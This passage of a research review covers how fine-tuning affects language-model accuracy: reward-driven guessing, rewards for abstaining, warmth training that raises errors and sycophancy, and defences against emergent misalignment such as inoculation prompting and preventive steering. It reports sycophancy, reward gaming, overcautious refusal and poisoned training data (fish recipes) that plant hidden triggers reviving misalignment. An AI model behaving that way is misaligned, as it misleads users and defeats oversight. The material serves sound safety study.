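| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse with a small loss of accuracy. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, needed a higher proportion of unanswerable problems in its training data. At 30 per cent, it refused about 90 per cent of unanswerable questions. At 50 per cent, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55 to 45 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 per cent for Llama.

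The new reward still gives no credit for admitting ignorance about a solvable problem. Suppose a model sees a 10 per cent chance that a problem has no answer, and would solve it with probability p if it has one. The average reward is 0.1 for refusing and 0.9 × p for answering, so refusing is better only if p is below about 11 per cent. The training mainly teaches a model to spot questions that have no answer, rather than to recognise when an answerable question is too hard for it.

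The results on factual questions are also less conclusive than they look, because all five tests of *answerable* questions were mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would score 100 per cent on the unanswerable ones, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99 per cent could partly reflect excessive caution. Some of the training data encouraged such caution. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems rewritten by o3-mini, about 13 per cent were not validly unanswerable.

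### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, attribute a broader loss of truthfulness to reinforcement fine-tuning. They compared six chat models with six reasoning models from the same families on three tests. TruthfulQA and HalluQA contain questions that invite false answers, and in HaluEval the model chooses which of two answers is correct. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs, and for an OpenAI pair tested separately.

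| Chat model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53 → 45 | 71 → 52 | 59 → 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 37 → 7 | 38 → 12 | 32 → 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26 → 9 | 37 → 15 | 12 → 5 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59 → 62 | 63 → 70 | 53 → 56 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against reinforcement fine-tuning than it seems. Four of the six reasoning models, including the two with "Distill" in their names here, showed large losses after supervised fine-tuning that taught them to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1 itself went through both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. In the one OpenAI pair, the reasoning model, o1, was instead more truthful than GPT-4o on all three tests.

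Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. Choosing between two answers at random would give 50 per cent on HaluEval, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain a score of 12 per cent. The model may be answering in a format that the test's scoring doesn't recognise, or systematically choosing the false option.

Li and Ng looked at 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to a false step in the reasoning. A reward that depends only on the final answer does nothing to correct such steps. From a simplified right-or-wrong reward, they derive three ways in which this could lead to hallucination:

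- *Noisy updates.* If the model finds the right answer with probability p, the typical size of the noise in a single update, relative to the average update, is √((1 − p) / p). That is 1 when p is 50 per cent and about 10 when p is 1 per cent, so training on hard questions is unstable.
- *Exploration.* To find rare right answers, the model has to keep trying varied ones, and many of those will be false.
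- *Dead ends.* If the model is certain of a wrong answer, it never samples the right one. Every sample scores 0, and the basic method then makes no change.

These arguments explain why a model may fail to learn a fact or stay wrong about it. They do less to explain why it would start to miss questions it used to get right, and they are not based on measurements of the twelve models.

The remedy is better supported. Li and Ng's reward adds a factual check of each sentence in the reasoning. A separate model compares the sentence with a passage from Wikipedia and gives it 1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total is

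reward = 1 or 0 for the final answer + average sentence score

The training also encourages supported sentences within an answer and discourages contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer is right.

Li and Ng trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B this way on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions. Truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38 to 58 per cent, and the score on 500 maths problems from 36 to 76 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement on the same mixture did worse on mathematics and HaluEval. Reinforcement can therefore make a model more factual if the reward includes a fact check, but this method needs a reliable source to check against.

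Scores that count false claims can also mislead when answer length changes. Suppose a model writes 20 claims per answer before training, 2 of them false, and 5 claims after training, 1 of them false. The number of false claims has halved, but the error rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. A score based on the share of true claims would reflect this increase, but a model could still raise that score by leaving out everything difficult.

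An average over sentences has the opposite weakness, because padding raises it. One supported and one contradicted sentence average 0. Adding eight more supported sentences raises the average to 0.8 without correcting the error. In Li and Ng's experiment, answers were about as long under the new reward as under ordinary reinforcement, so neither brevity nor padding is likely to explain the higher factuality score.

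### Preference training and lost calibration

Developers also reinforce models on human preferences, with mixed effects on factual accuracy. OpenAI's paper cites studies in which preference training made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The best-known drawback is worse calibration. In charts that OpenAI published in 2023, the pretrained GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much poorer after reinforcement learning.

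The formula for the best answer probabilities under a KL penalty shows how this can happen without any loss of knowledge. Suppose that a base model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, and that these match how often such options are right. If raters give the right answer 1 point, the average rewards are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, training would raise the first option's probability from 60 to 99 per cent. That option would still be right only 60 per cent of the time, so the model's probabilities would no longer reflect how uncertain the answer is.

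A loss of calibration in this sense is not always a fault. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that has learned not to state falsehoods should differ from a calibrated base model, because the base model's errors follow from its calibration. The loss matters when developers want to use a model's probabilities to decide when it should abstain.

### New facts can damage old ones

Supervised fine-tuning can lower accuracy even on questions the model used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained the small Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. They also tracked known facts left out of the training.

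Accuracy on the left-out facts reached 93 per cent within the first two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy on the left-out facts stayed high and ended at 96 per cent. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

The researchers considered three explanations. The model might have learned to answer whether or not it knows the answer, it might have run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To distinguish between these explanations, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes.

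The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real places fell by no more than 4 points after it learned a million places with coded names, but by 39 points after it learned a million with realistic names. If the cause were a habit of answering or a lack of capacity, both kinds should have done similar damage. With 10,000 new places, the loss grew as the names became more realistic, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

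Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory that links the activations for a subject to an answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also changes how strongly it favours Greece for Milan:

change for Milan = learning rate × effect on "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

If the overlap is large, enough such changes can push "Greece" above "Italy". A random code overlaps little with Milan, so learning the code does little harm. The superposition account explains shifts in personality by the same kind of local spread.

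The remedy, *self-distillation*, holds the model's answers close to those of an earlier copy. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and continued with

loss = error on the examples + λ × D(frozen copy ‖ model)

where D is the KL divergence and λ sets the strength of the pull. The loss on left-out facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

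Restricting changes to the weights worked much less well. LoRA, weight decay and penalties on moving the weights all left final accuracy on the left-out facts between 78 and 84 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for self-distillation. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1 per cent of the new ones, so this method is useful only when the trainers want to teach a style or a format.

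The damage was smaller with realistic data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, accuracy on left-out facts ended only 2.6 points below where the model started, though 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any of the runs. Self-distillation kept accuracy within 1.7 points of that peak, and an automated judge rated the resulting answers slightly better.

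Reinforcement with a right-or-wrong reward is less prone to this problem. The model learns from its own answers, so training can't reward a fact that the model never produces, and it has fewer chances to overwrite old facts with new ones. *RL's Razor* likewise finds that reinforcement disturbs earlier abilities less than imitation does. The typical fault of reinforcement is that the model keeps the facts it has but stops admitting when it doesn't know something.

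### Rewarding "I don't know"

If the reward causes the guessing, a different reward should reduce it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule with k = 1. For comparison, it trained other models with a two-way reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

The training method samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that beat the group's average reward more likely. Under the three-way reward, an abstention scores 0, so it beats the average only when wrong answers outnumber right ones and pull the average below zero. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where its attempts usually fail, in line with the 50 per cent threshold. Under the two-way reward, an abstention never beats the average.

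The results below are averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
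| Imitation of correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Preference training (RLHF) | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-way reward also produced the hallucination tax on factual questions, where both models stopped abstaining and gave more wrong answers. Training by imitation had the same effect because every example contained an answer. It also lowered accuracy.

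The two-way reward raised accuracy, however, which could mean that reinforcement helps models recall stored facts. More guessing would also raise accuracy. Llama began to answer the 14.8 per cent of questions it used to decline, and its accuracy rose by 4.6 points. If all of the gain came from those questions, it got 31 per cent of them right, which is less than its 38 per cent on the questions it had answered before, so guessing is enough to explain the gain. Qwen's attempts rose by 15.1 points and its accuracy by 5.9. On the same assumption, it got 39 per cent of the new questions right, well above its earlier 27 per cent. The questions a model declines ought to be harder than the rest, so Qwen had probably become better at recalling facts.

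Models have room to improve in this way because they often fail to use information they have learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist with details that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight model configurations, models chose the wrong person between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the time. Many made these errors despite correctly answering a separate question about the deciding fact. Kaplan and colleagues also cite work in which reasoning before answering helped a model recall facts it otherwise failed to give. Rewarding right answers could strengthen whatever steps lead to successful recall, though none of these studies tests that directly.

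The three-way reward cut wrong answers by about four fifths in Qwen and three fifths in Llama. When the trained models answered, they were right about 60 per cent of the time. Right answers fell by 4.1 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama compared with the untrained models, and were 10.0 and 5.7 points lower than with the two-way reward. Qwen's right answers exceeded its wrong ones by only 5.7 points, and a model that always abstained would score 0 on that measure. Most of Qwen's improvement therefore came from giving fewer wrong answers.

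Llama did better with access to retrieved documents. On one of the four sets, its wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent and its right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. So a model can learn to answer more accurately and abstain more often in the same training run.

Teaching the model to abstain by imitation was less precise. In one method, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the label to "I don't know" if every answer was wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the labels. Without documents, Qwen then answered 11.3 per cent of the questions wrongly, about as few as under the three-way reward, but answered only 9.8 per cent correctly because it had learned to decline many questions it could have answered.

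A fixed penalty of 1 suits uses in which a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right answer does good. A hospital might want answers only when the model is 90 per cent sure, which would require a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each test question to check whether a single model adjusts to it. Developers could also vary the stated penalty during reinforcement fine-tuning. All four 2025 models scored below zero at the higher penalties, which suggests that such training is needed.

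## Does a warmer personality cost accuracy?

Fine-tuning meant only to change a model's tone can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five chat models to sound warmer, and all five then gave more wrong answers. Later experiments cast doubt on how much of that loss comes from warmth itself and suggest that better training data could avoid at least part of it.

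### The warmth experiment

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts. The team then trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

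Each model answered four sets of questions in free text before and after this training, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent.

| Questions | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

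In a regression that allowed for differences between models and tests, the overall rise in errors was 7.43 percentage points. In one example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), an original model was asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and replied that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified documents supported the idea that he escaped.

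The study left refusals out of the error rates, except on the conspiracy questions, where refusing counted as correct. It therefore measured false statements and can't show whether warm models also became less willing to say "I don't know".

The accuracy gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user showed deference to the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

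The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals also grew when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rates were then 11 percentage points higher, or 12.1 if the user also expressed an emotion. In the study, the gap was 6.8 points when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so sycophancy, the warm models' greater readiness to accept a false belief, accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

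### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The abstract says that warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 points higher, and the university's announcement repeats this as the main result. The article does not explain where that range comes from, and none of the average increases it reports exceeds 12.1 points. The range probably describes the worst combinations of model, test and situation.

The models differed a lot in how much accuracy they lost. Among the three that Ibrahim and colleagues used for further controls, the largest losses on their charts are roughly 6 points for GPT-4o and 25 for Qwen-32b. For an ordinary question, 7.43 points is the better estimate of the average loss.

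### What the controls rule out

The warm models did about as well as the originals on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and on school mathematics, which suggests that fine-tuning did not damage their knowledge in general. The exception was the smallest model, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the training does not seem to have weakened their safety habits.

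Answer length explains very little of the rise in errors. Warm answers were 143 characters shorter on average, but each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 points lower. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a rise of 6.99 points.

The most informative control used the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. After this training, the error rates of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so neither fine-tuning on these conversations nor rewriting the replies is enough to cause the loss of accuracy. The comparison is less well controlled for GPT-4o, because cold training was unstable and the researchers used smaller training steps than for the warm version.

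In the last control, the researchers left the weights unchanged and asked for warmth in a system prompt. Accuracy still fell, though less and not as consistently. When users stated false beliefs, it fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. The trade-off therefore also occurs without fine-tuning.

### Why warmth might bring agreement with it

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the link from human writing. People who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone, so warm language and accommodation occur together in the training text. Making a model warmer would then make it more accommodating. The persona selection model leads to the same prediction, since a comforting friend is a familiar character who doesn't always correct people. The large effect of sadness fits this explanation, but the study did not test it directly.

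Role-play offers some support for the idea that warmth reduces accuracy. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters and respond to users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations as high as 0.87. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, the more agreeable characters agreed less often, with a correlation of −0.48.

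Most of the models were also less sycophantic when playing a character than when acting as the standard assistant. Llama 3.1 8B's average agreement score fell from 0.36 as the assistant to 0.05 in character. The statements were opinions, so agreeing was not necessarily a factual error, but the result suggests that the standard assistant is already more accommodating than most characters a model can play.

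### Did the rewriting change more than the tone?

The main doubt about the warmth study is that its training data may have taught the models to soften corrections. The researchers compared a random sample of only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so they could have missed cases where GPT-4o softened a correction while making it friendlier. The instructions also asked for reassurance and for validation of users' feelings, so some accommodation was part of what the study meant by warmth. The cold control can't settle this, because the warm and cold replies may differ in other ways too. A better comparison would include a model trained on the original replies.

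An independent follow-up included that comparison. It trained versions of a chat model on plain, warm and cold replies to about 2,500 real questions, and others on plain replies with only emojis or an opening compliment added. Each version then talked to a simulated user who became more delusional over ten turns. The warm version went along with the delusions more than the plain one did, and the cold version did so less. Compliments seemed to make the model slightly worse, while emojis had no clear effect.

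The compliment result is interesting because the rest of each training reply was unchanged. Training may have brought out a sycophantic persona, or the compliment may act as a prompt, since the model writes the rest of its reply after it. But the test had only nine scripts, and on a close reading the warm and plain conversations were more alike than different. The follow-up also failed to reproduce part of the original result, using its own code and data. When users suggested a wrong answer, about as many of the model's answers improved as got worse.

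A larger study, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), found little or no extra loss of accuracy from warmth. The researchers rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models on either the original or the warm replies. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before training, after training on the original replies, and after training on the warm ones.

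| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 / 65 / 65 | 66 / 64 / 60 | 59 / 57 / 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 / 73 / 76 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 66 / 63 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 73 / 70 / 71 | 49 / 35 / 44 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

The warm versions did about as well as the plain ones on average across the nine comparisons. Most of the loss in accuracy came from fine-tuning on these conversations, which have little in common with the tests.

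However, this study used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. The original study also found that warmth had little effect on a multiple-choice test, and a model that picks the right option may still obscure the truth when it writes freely. The new result shows that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy without changing the model's tone, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmless in conversation.

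Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. With warm replies, scores on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA fell by no more than 3 points. But this training added little warmth. Llama's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.47 to 3.61 out of 5, compared with 4.28 after training on the warm conversations.

Honesty under pressure fell more. The test used prompts that pushed the models towards disinformation, and checked whether their replies contradicted the beliefs they otherwise stated. Honesty fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three warm models. When the training replies were warm only for emotional topics, and direct, firm or professional elsewhere, the changes were −8, +20 and −6 points. This supports the view that *indiscriminate* warmth reduces honesty. The evidence is thin, though, because the test has only 125 prompts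 and its scores also swung widely after training on the original replies.

### Warmth as a reward

The *Nature* study used only supervised fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Rewarding warmth might reduce accuracy less, because reinforcement learning tends to keep a model closer to its starting point. It might also reduce accuracy more if the judge scores agreement as warmth. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update involved a reward, but it changed several things at once.

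In one small direct test, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward based mainly on a judge model's ratings of empathy. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35 to 29 per cent and its honesty under pressure from 26 to 20 per cent. Its TruthfulQA score did not change, and its medical knowledge improved slightly.

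The pattern resembles the one from imitation, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a single run, with no comparison model trained with a reward unrelated to empathy. The drop in honesty amounts to seven or eight of the 125 prompts. TriviaQA scoring required the exact wording of the answer, so a chattier reply could be marked wrong even if it was correct.

### Other traits and test scores

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of traits than warmth alone in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They induced high and low levels of the "Big Five" traits from human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They did this by strengthening or suppressing selected neurons while the model ran, without any training.

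In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personality settings raised average scores for following instructions by 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten also lowered scores on a test of multi-step reasoning, by as much as 39.5 points for low extraversion. Because opposite traits moved the scores in the same direction, much of the effect probably came from disturbing the neurons, regardless of the resulting personality.

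The difference between the high and low settings of a trait is better evidence about personality. Averaged over all models and tests, high openness scored 11.2 points above low openness, and high agreeableness scored 6.5 points above low agreeableness. The agreeableness result fits the finding that warm models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics. But none of these tests required the model to contradict anyone, which is when warmth seems most likely to reduce accuracy. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning and mathematics were largest at 7 billion parameters and much smaller at 14 billion, so they may not carry over to leading models.

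### A necessity or a default?

Warmth and accuracy do not conflict in principle. A reply to a sad user can be both comforting and correct about the shape of the Earth. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude only that the two qualities may not be independent "by default". They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, or rewarding both qualities together, but they have not tested either approach.

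Experiments on activations suggest that warmth and sycophancy are linked but partly separable. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered the older Llama 2 7B away from sycophancy. Its sycophancy score fell from 85.0 to 46.0, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth as well raised warmth only to 30.0. When the researchers first removed the overlap between the two steering directions, warmth rose to about 43. With both directions applied, sycophancy was 51.5 whether or not they removed the overlap.

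Flattery and false agreement may be easier to separate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that praising users and agreeing with their mistakes lie along distinct directions, and that researchers can steer each without affecting the other.

A prompt can make a model slightly warmer with little loss of accuracy. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate, its empathy score rose from 3.67 to 3.79 and its TriviaQA score hardly changed. A prompt for constant warmth raised the empathy score to 4.34 but cut the TriviaQA score from 73 to 62 per cent, though some of that loss may again be due to wording.

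Newer models still have the problem. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A prompt to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge users' feelings appropriately. In a test of four models, two still showed this increase when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

The loss of accuracy is therefore probably avoidable, although nobody has yet trained a model to be much warmer and shown that it stayed as accurate. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on warm replies that openly correct the user and another on neutral replies with the same corrections, then compare their free-text answers. If the warm copy made more errors, the content of the examples could not be the reason.

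## Can a change of training alone prevent the shift?

Changes in training can prevent most of the shift with the same network architecture. But some of them also keep the model from learning its task, and with others the misbehaviour returns when a prompt resembles the training data. Few of the experiments measured factual accuracy.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

The easiest method changes only the prompts in the training data. In *inoculation prompting*, trainers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, fine-tune the model on the same answers, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. It relies on the same logic as the teaching control, in which users asked for the insecure code.

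In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on harmless traits. They rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when it answered unrelated requests. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model still answered those requests in English, though often in capitals.

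The method also reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of three kinds of training data: insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and answers expressing odd tastes in art and music. Broad misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

The prompt's wording has to describe the problem. A prompt saying that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors protected the model, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, which leaves training with less to correct. Training reduces a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. The loss is 4.6 when p is 1 per cent, but 0.5 if the prompt has raised p to 60 per cent.

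Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for this explanation. In four of five cases, the prompts that drew more bad behaviour from the untrained model also tended to give better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, no prompt drew reward hacking from a Qwen base model, yet several still protected it, which is harder to explain this way.

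In one of their experiments, they trained the small Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution and the assistant praised it. The model then tended to confirm wrong solutions too. When the training prompts also stated that the user was right, the trained model was less sycophantic, both on these problems and on others. Most such prompts slightly lowered accuracy on the trained problems and raised it on a related task.

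Small changes in wording could undo the benefit. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The prompts can also do harm when the data contains nothing to inoculate against. In one setting, adding them to clean data made the model worse at following instructions.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) got the best result by relabelling insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B fell from about 5 per cent to 0 of 800 answers in each of three training runs. The share of the model's coherent programs that were insecure also fell, from 28 per cent to about 10, so here inoculation weakened the narrow behaviour as well. They measured ability only through code quality, so the effect on the model's factual knowledge is unknown.

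These results probably overstate the protection, because the right cue can bring misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculated models trained on insecure code, the Hitler persona and obvious lies. The models behaved well on the usual questions, but became misaligned again when given the inoculation prompt or harmless system prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller but persisted when the model learned from its own answers or when the training data included reasoning. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production reinforcement learning.

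### Supplying the trait during training

Runjin Chen's group, which introduced persona vectors, proposed a similar method that works on activations instead of prompts. In *preventive steering*, trainers add the vector for an unwanted trait while the model learns:

activations during training = usual activations + strength × "evil" vector

During training, the vector already supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to produce it to fit the bad examples. They may even move away from the trait to compensate. The trainers remove the vector afterwards.

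Steering *away* from the trait during training can make the shift worse. Drake and Eberstadt tried it while fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training, with the steering turned off.

| Steering during training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Away from the persona | 49.7% | 28.4% |
| Along a random direction | 15.5–19.4% | 12.0% |

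Their explanation is that the weights had to produce more of the trait to overcome the steering, and the excess remained when the steering ended. The increase appeared in all three training runs at each size.

Removing a direction entirely, unlike pushing against it, prevents the model from using that direction however hard training pushes. When Drake and Eberstadt did this during training on insecure code, 2.0 per cent of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 per cent when they removed a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code. Nadaf blocked several persona directions at once and found that the misalignment did not return during a second pass through the data.

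Softer penalties have worked less well. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested a penalty on misalignment features, but according to Nadaf it stopped working by the second pass through the training data. Chen's group had earlier penalised movement along a trait's direction, and the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that preventive steering worked very well in supervised fine-tuning but could stop a model from learning a task at all in reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since the model then has to find good answers by itself while the steering pushes it towards bad ones.

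### Adding good examples

Trainers can also mix good examples into the bad data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but with code this happened only when 75 per cent of the examples were bad.

A model can score low for misalignment on the usual questions and still give misaligned answers to others. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. After training on a mixture with 20 per cent poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. In their experiments with code, a mixture with only 5 per cent insecure examples still caused misalignment when a prompt asked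 for a Python string.

The model in the fish experiment did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, whereas Betley's group measured only 47.4 per cent accuracy in openly misaligned models. But none of the questions mentioned fish or the sea, so the test can't show whether the model also becomes less truthful when a cue brings out the other persona.

Choosing the good examples carefully makes them more effective. Kaczér and colleagues looked for answers that an aligned model finds likely and misaligned models find unlikely. They scored each example by

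(error of misaligned models − error of aligned model) / (error of aligned model + a small constant)

and mixed in those with the highest scores. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. The method fits the persona account, because the selected examples are ones that a malicious character would predict badly.

Good examples can also help after the shift has happened. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated GPT-4o's broad misalignment by retraining it on secure code. They got almost the same result with correct health advice, which left 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned after 35 training steps of four examples each. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned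 to their original level after 180 steps.

Even much longer retraining may suppress the new persona in ordinary conversation without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The resulting models could pass the usual test but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the code data.

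### Penalties for leaving the original model

Kaczér and colleagues compared a KL penalty with the other methods on four criteria. One was whether the model could still learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, since a customer may have a legitimate reason to teach it.

| Method | Prevents the broad shift | Learns harmless tasks | Can learn the narrow behaviour | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
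| KL penalty | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Preventive steering | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random good examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected good examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The KL penalty did badly on an artificial arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. Its failure on the narrow behaviour was probably due to the researchers calculating it on the training examples, where it opposed what those examples taught. Soligo's group instead penalised changes outside the training domain, and their model did learn the narrow behaviour. According to Kaczér and colleagues, though, a little further training without the penalty was enough to undo this protection and let the misalignment spread.

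The four criteria did not include factual accuracy. In the self-distillation experiment, a KL penalty helped the model retain facts it already knew, but the training data was harmless, so the result does not show whether one penalty can preserve both knowledge and character.

Penalising changes in the weights is a cruder approach. Drake and Eberstadt added such a penalty to full fine-tuning on insecure code. At the strongest setting, the penalty stopped the model from learning to write insecure code at all. There was almost no broad misalignment even without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty reduces it.

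### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt found that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code caused more misalignment with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters. They used the same data and number of training steps for both methods, and measured the share of misaligned answers to the usual eight questions.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
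|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The difference on insecure code is small but fairly consistent. Misalignment stayed below 1 per cent in all five training runs with full fine-tuning, while LoRA produced misalignment in four of five. The difference persisted when both methods used the same learning rate and software. Fully fine-tuned models often replied in code, which could have hidden misalignment, so the researchers used a prompt that made a related coding model answer mostly in prose. Even then, no more than 1.8 per cent of its coherent prose answers were misaligned.

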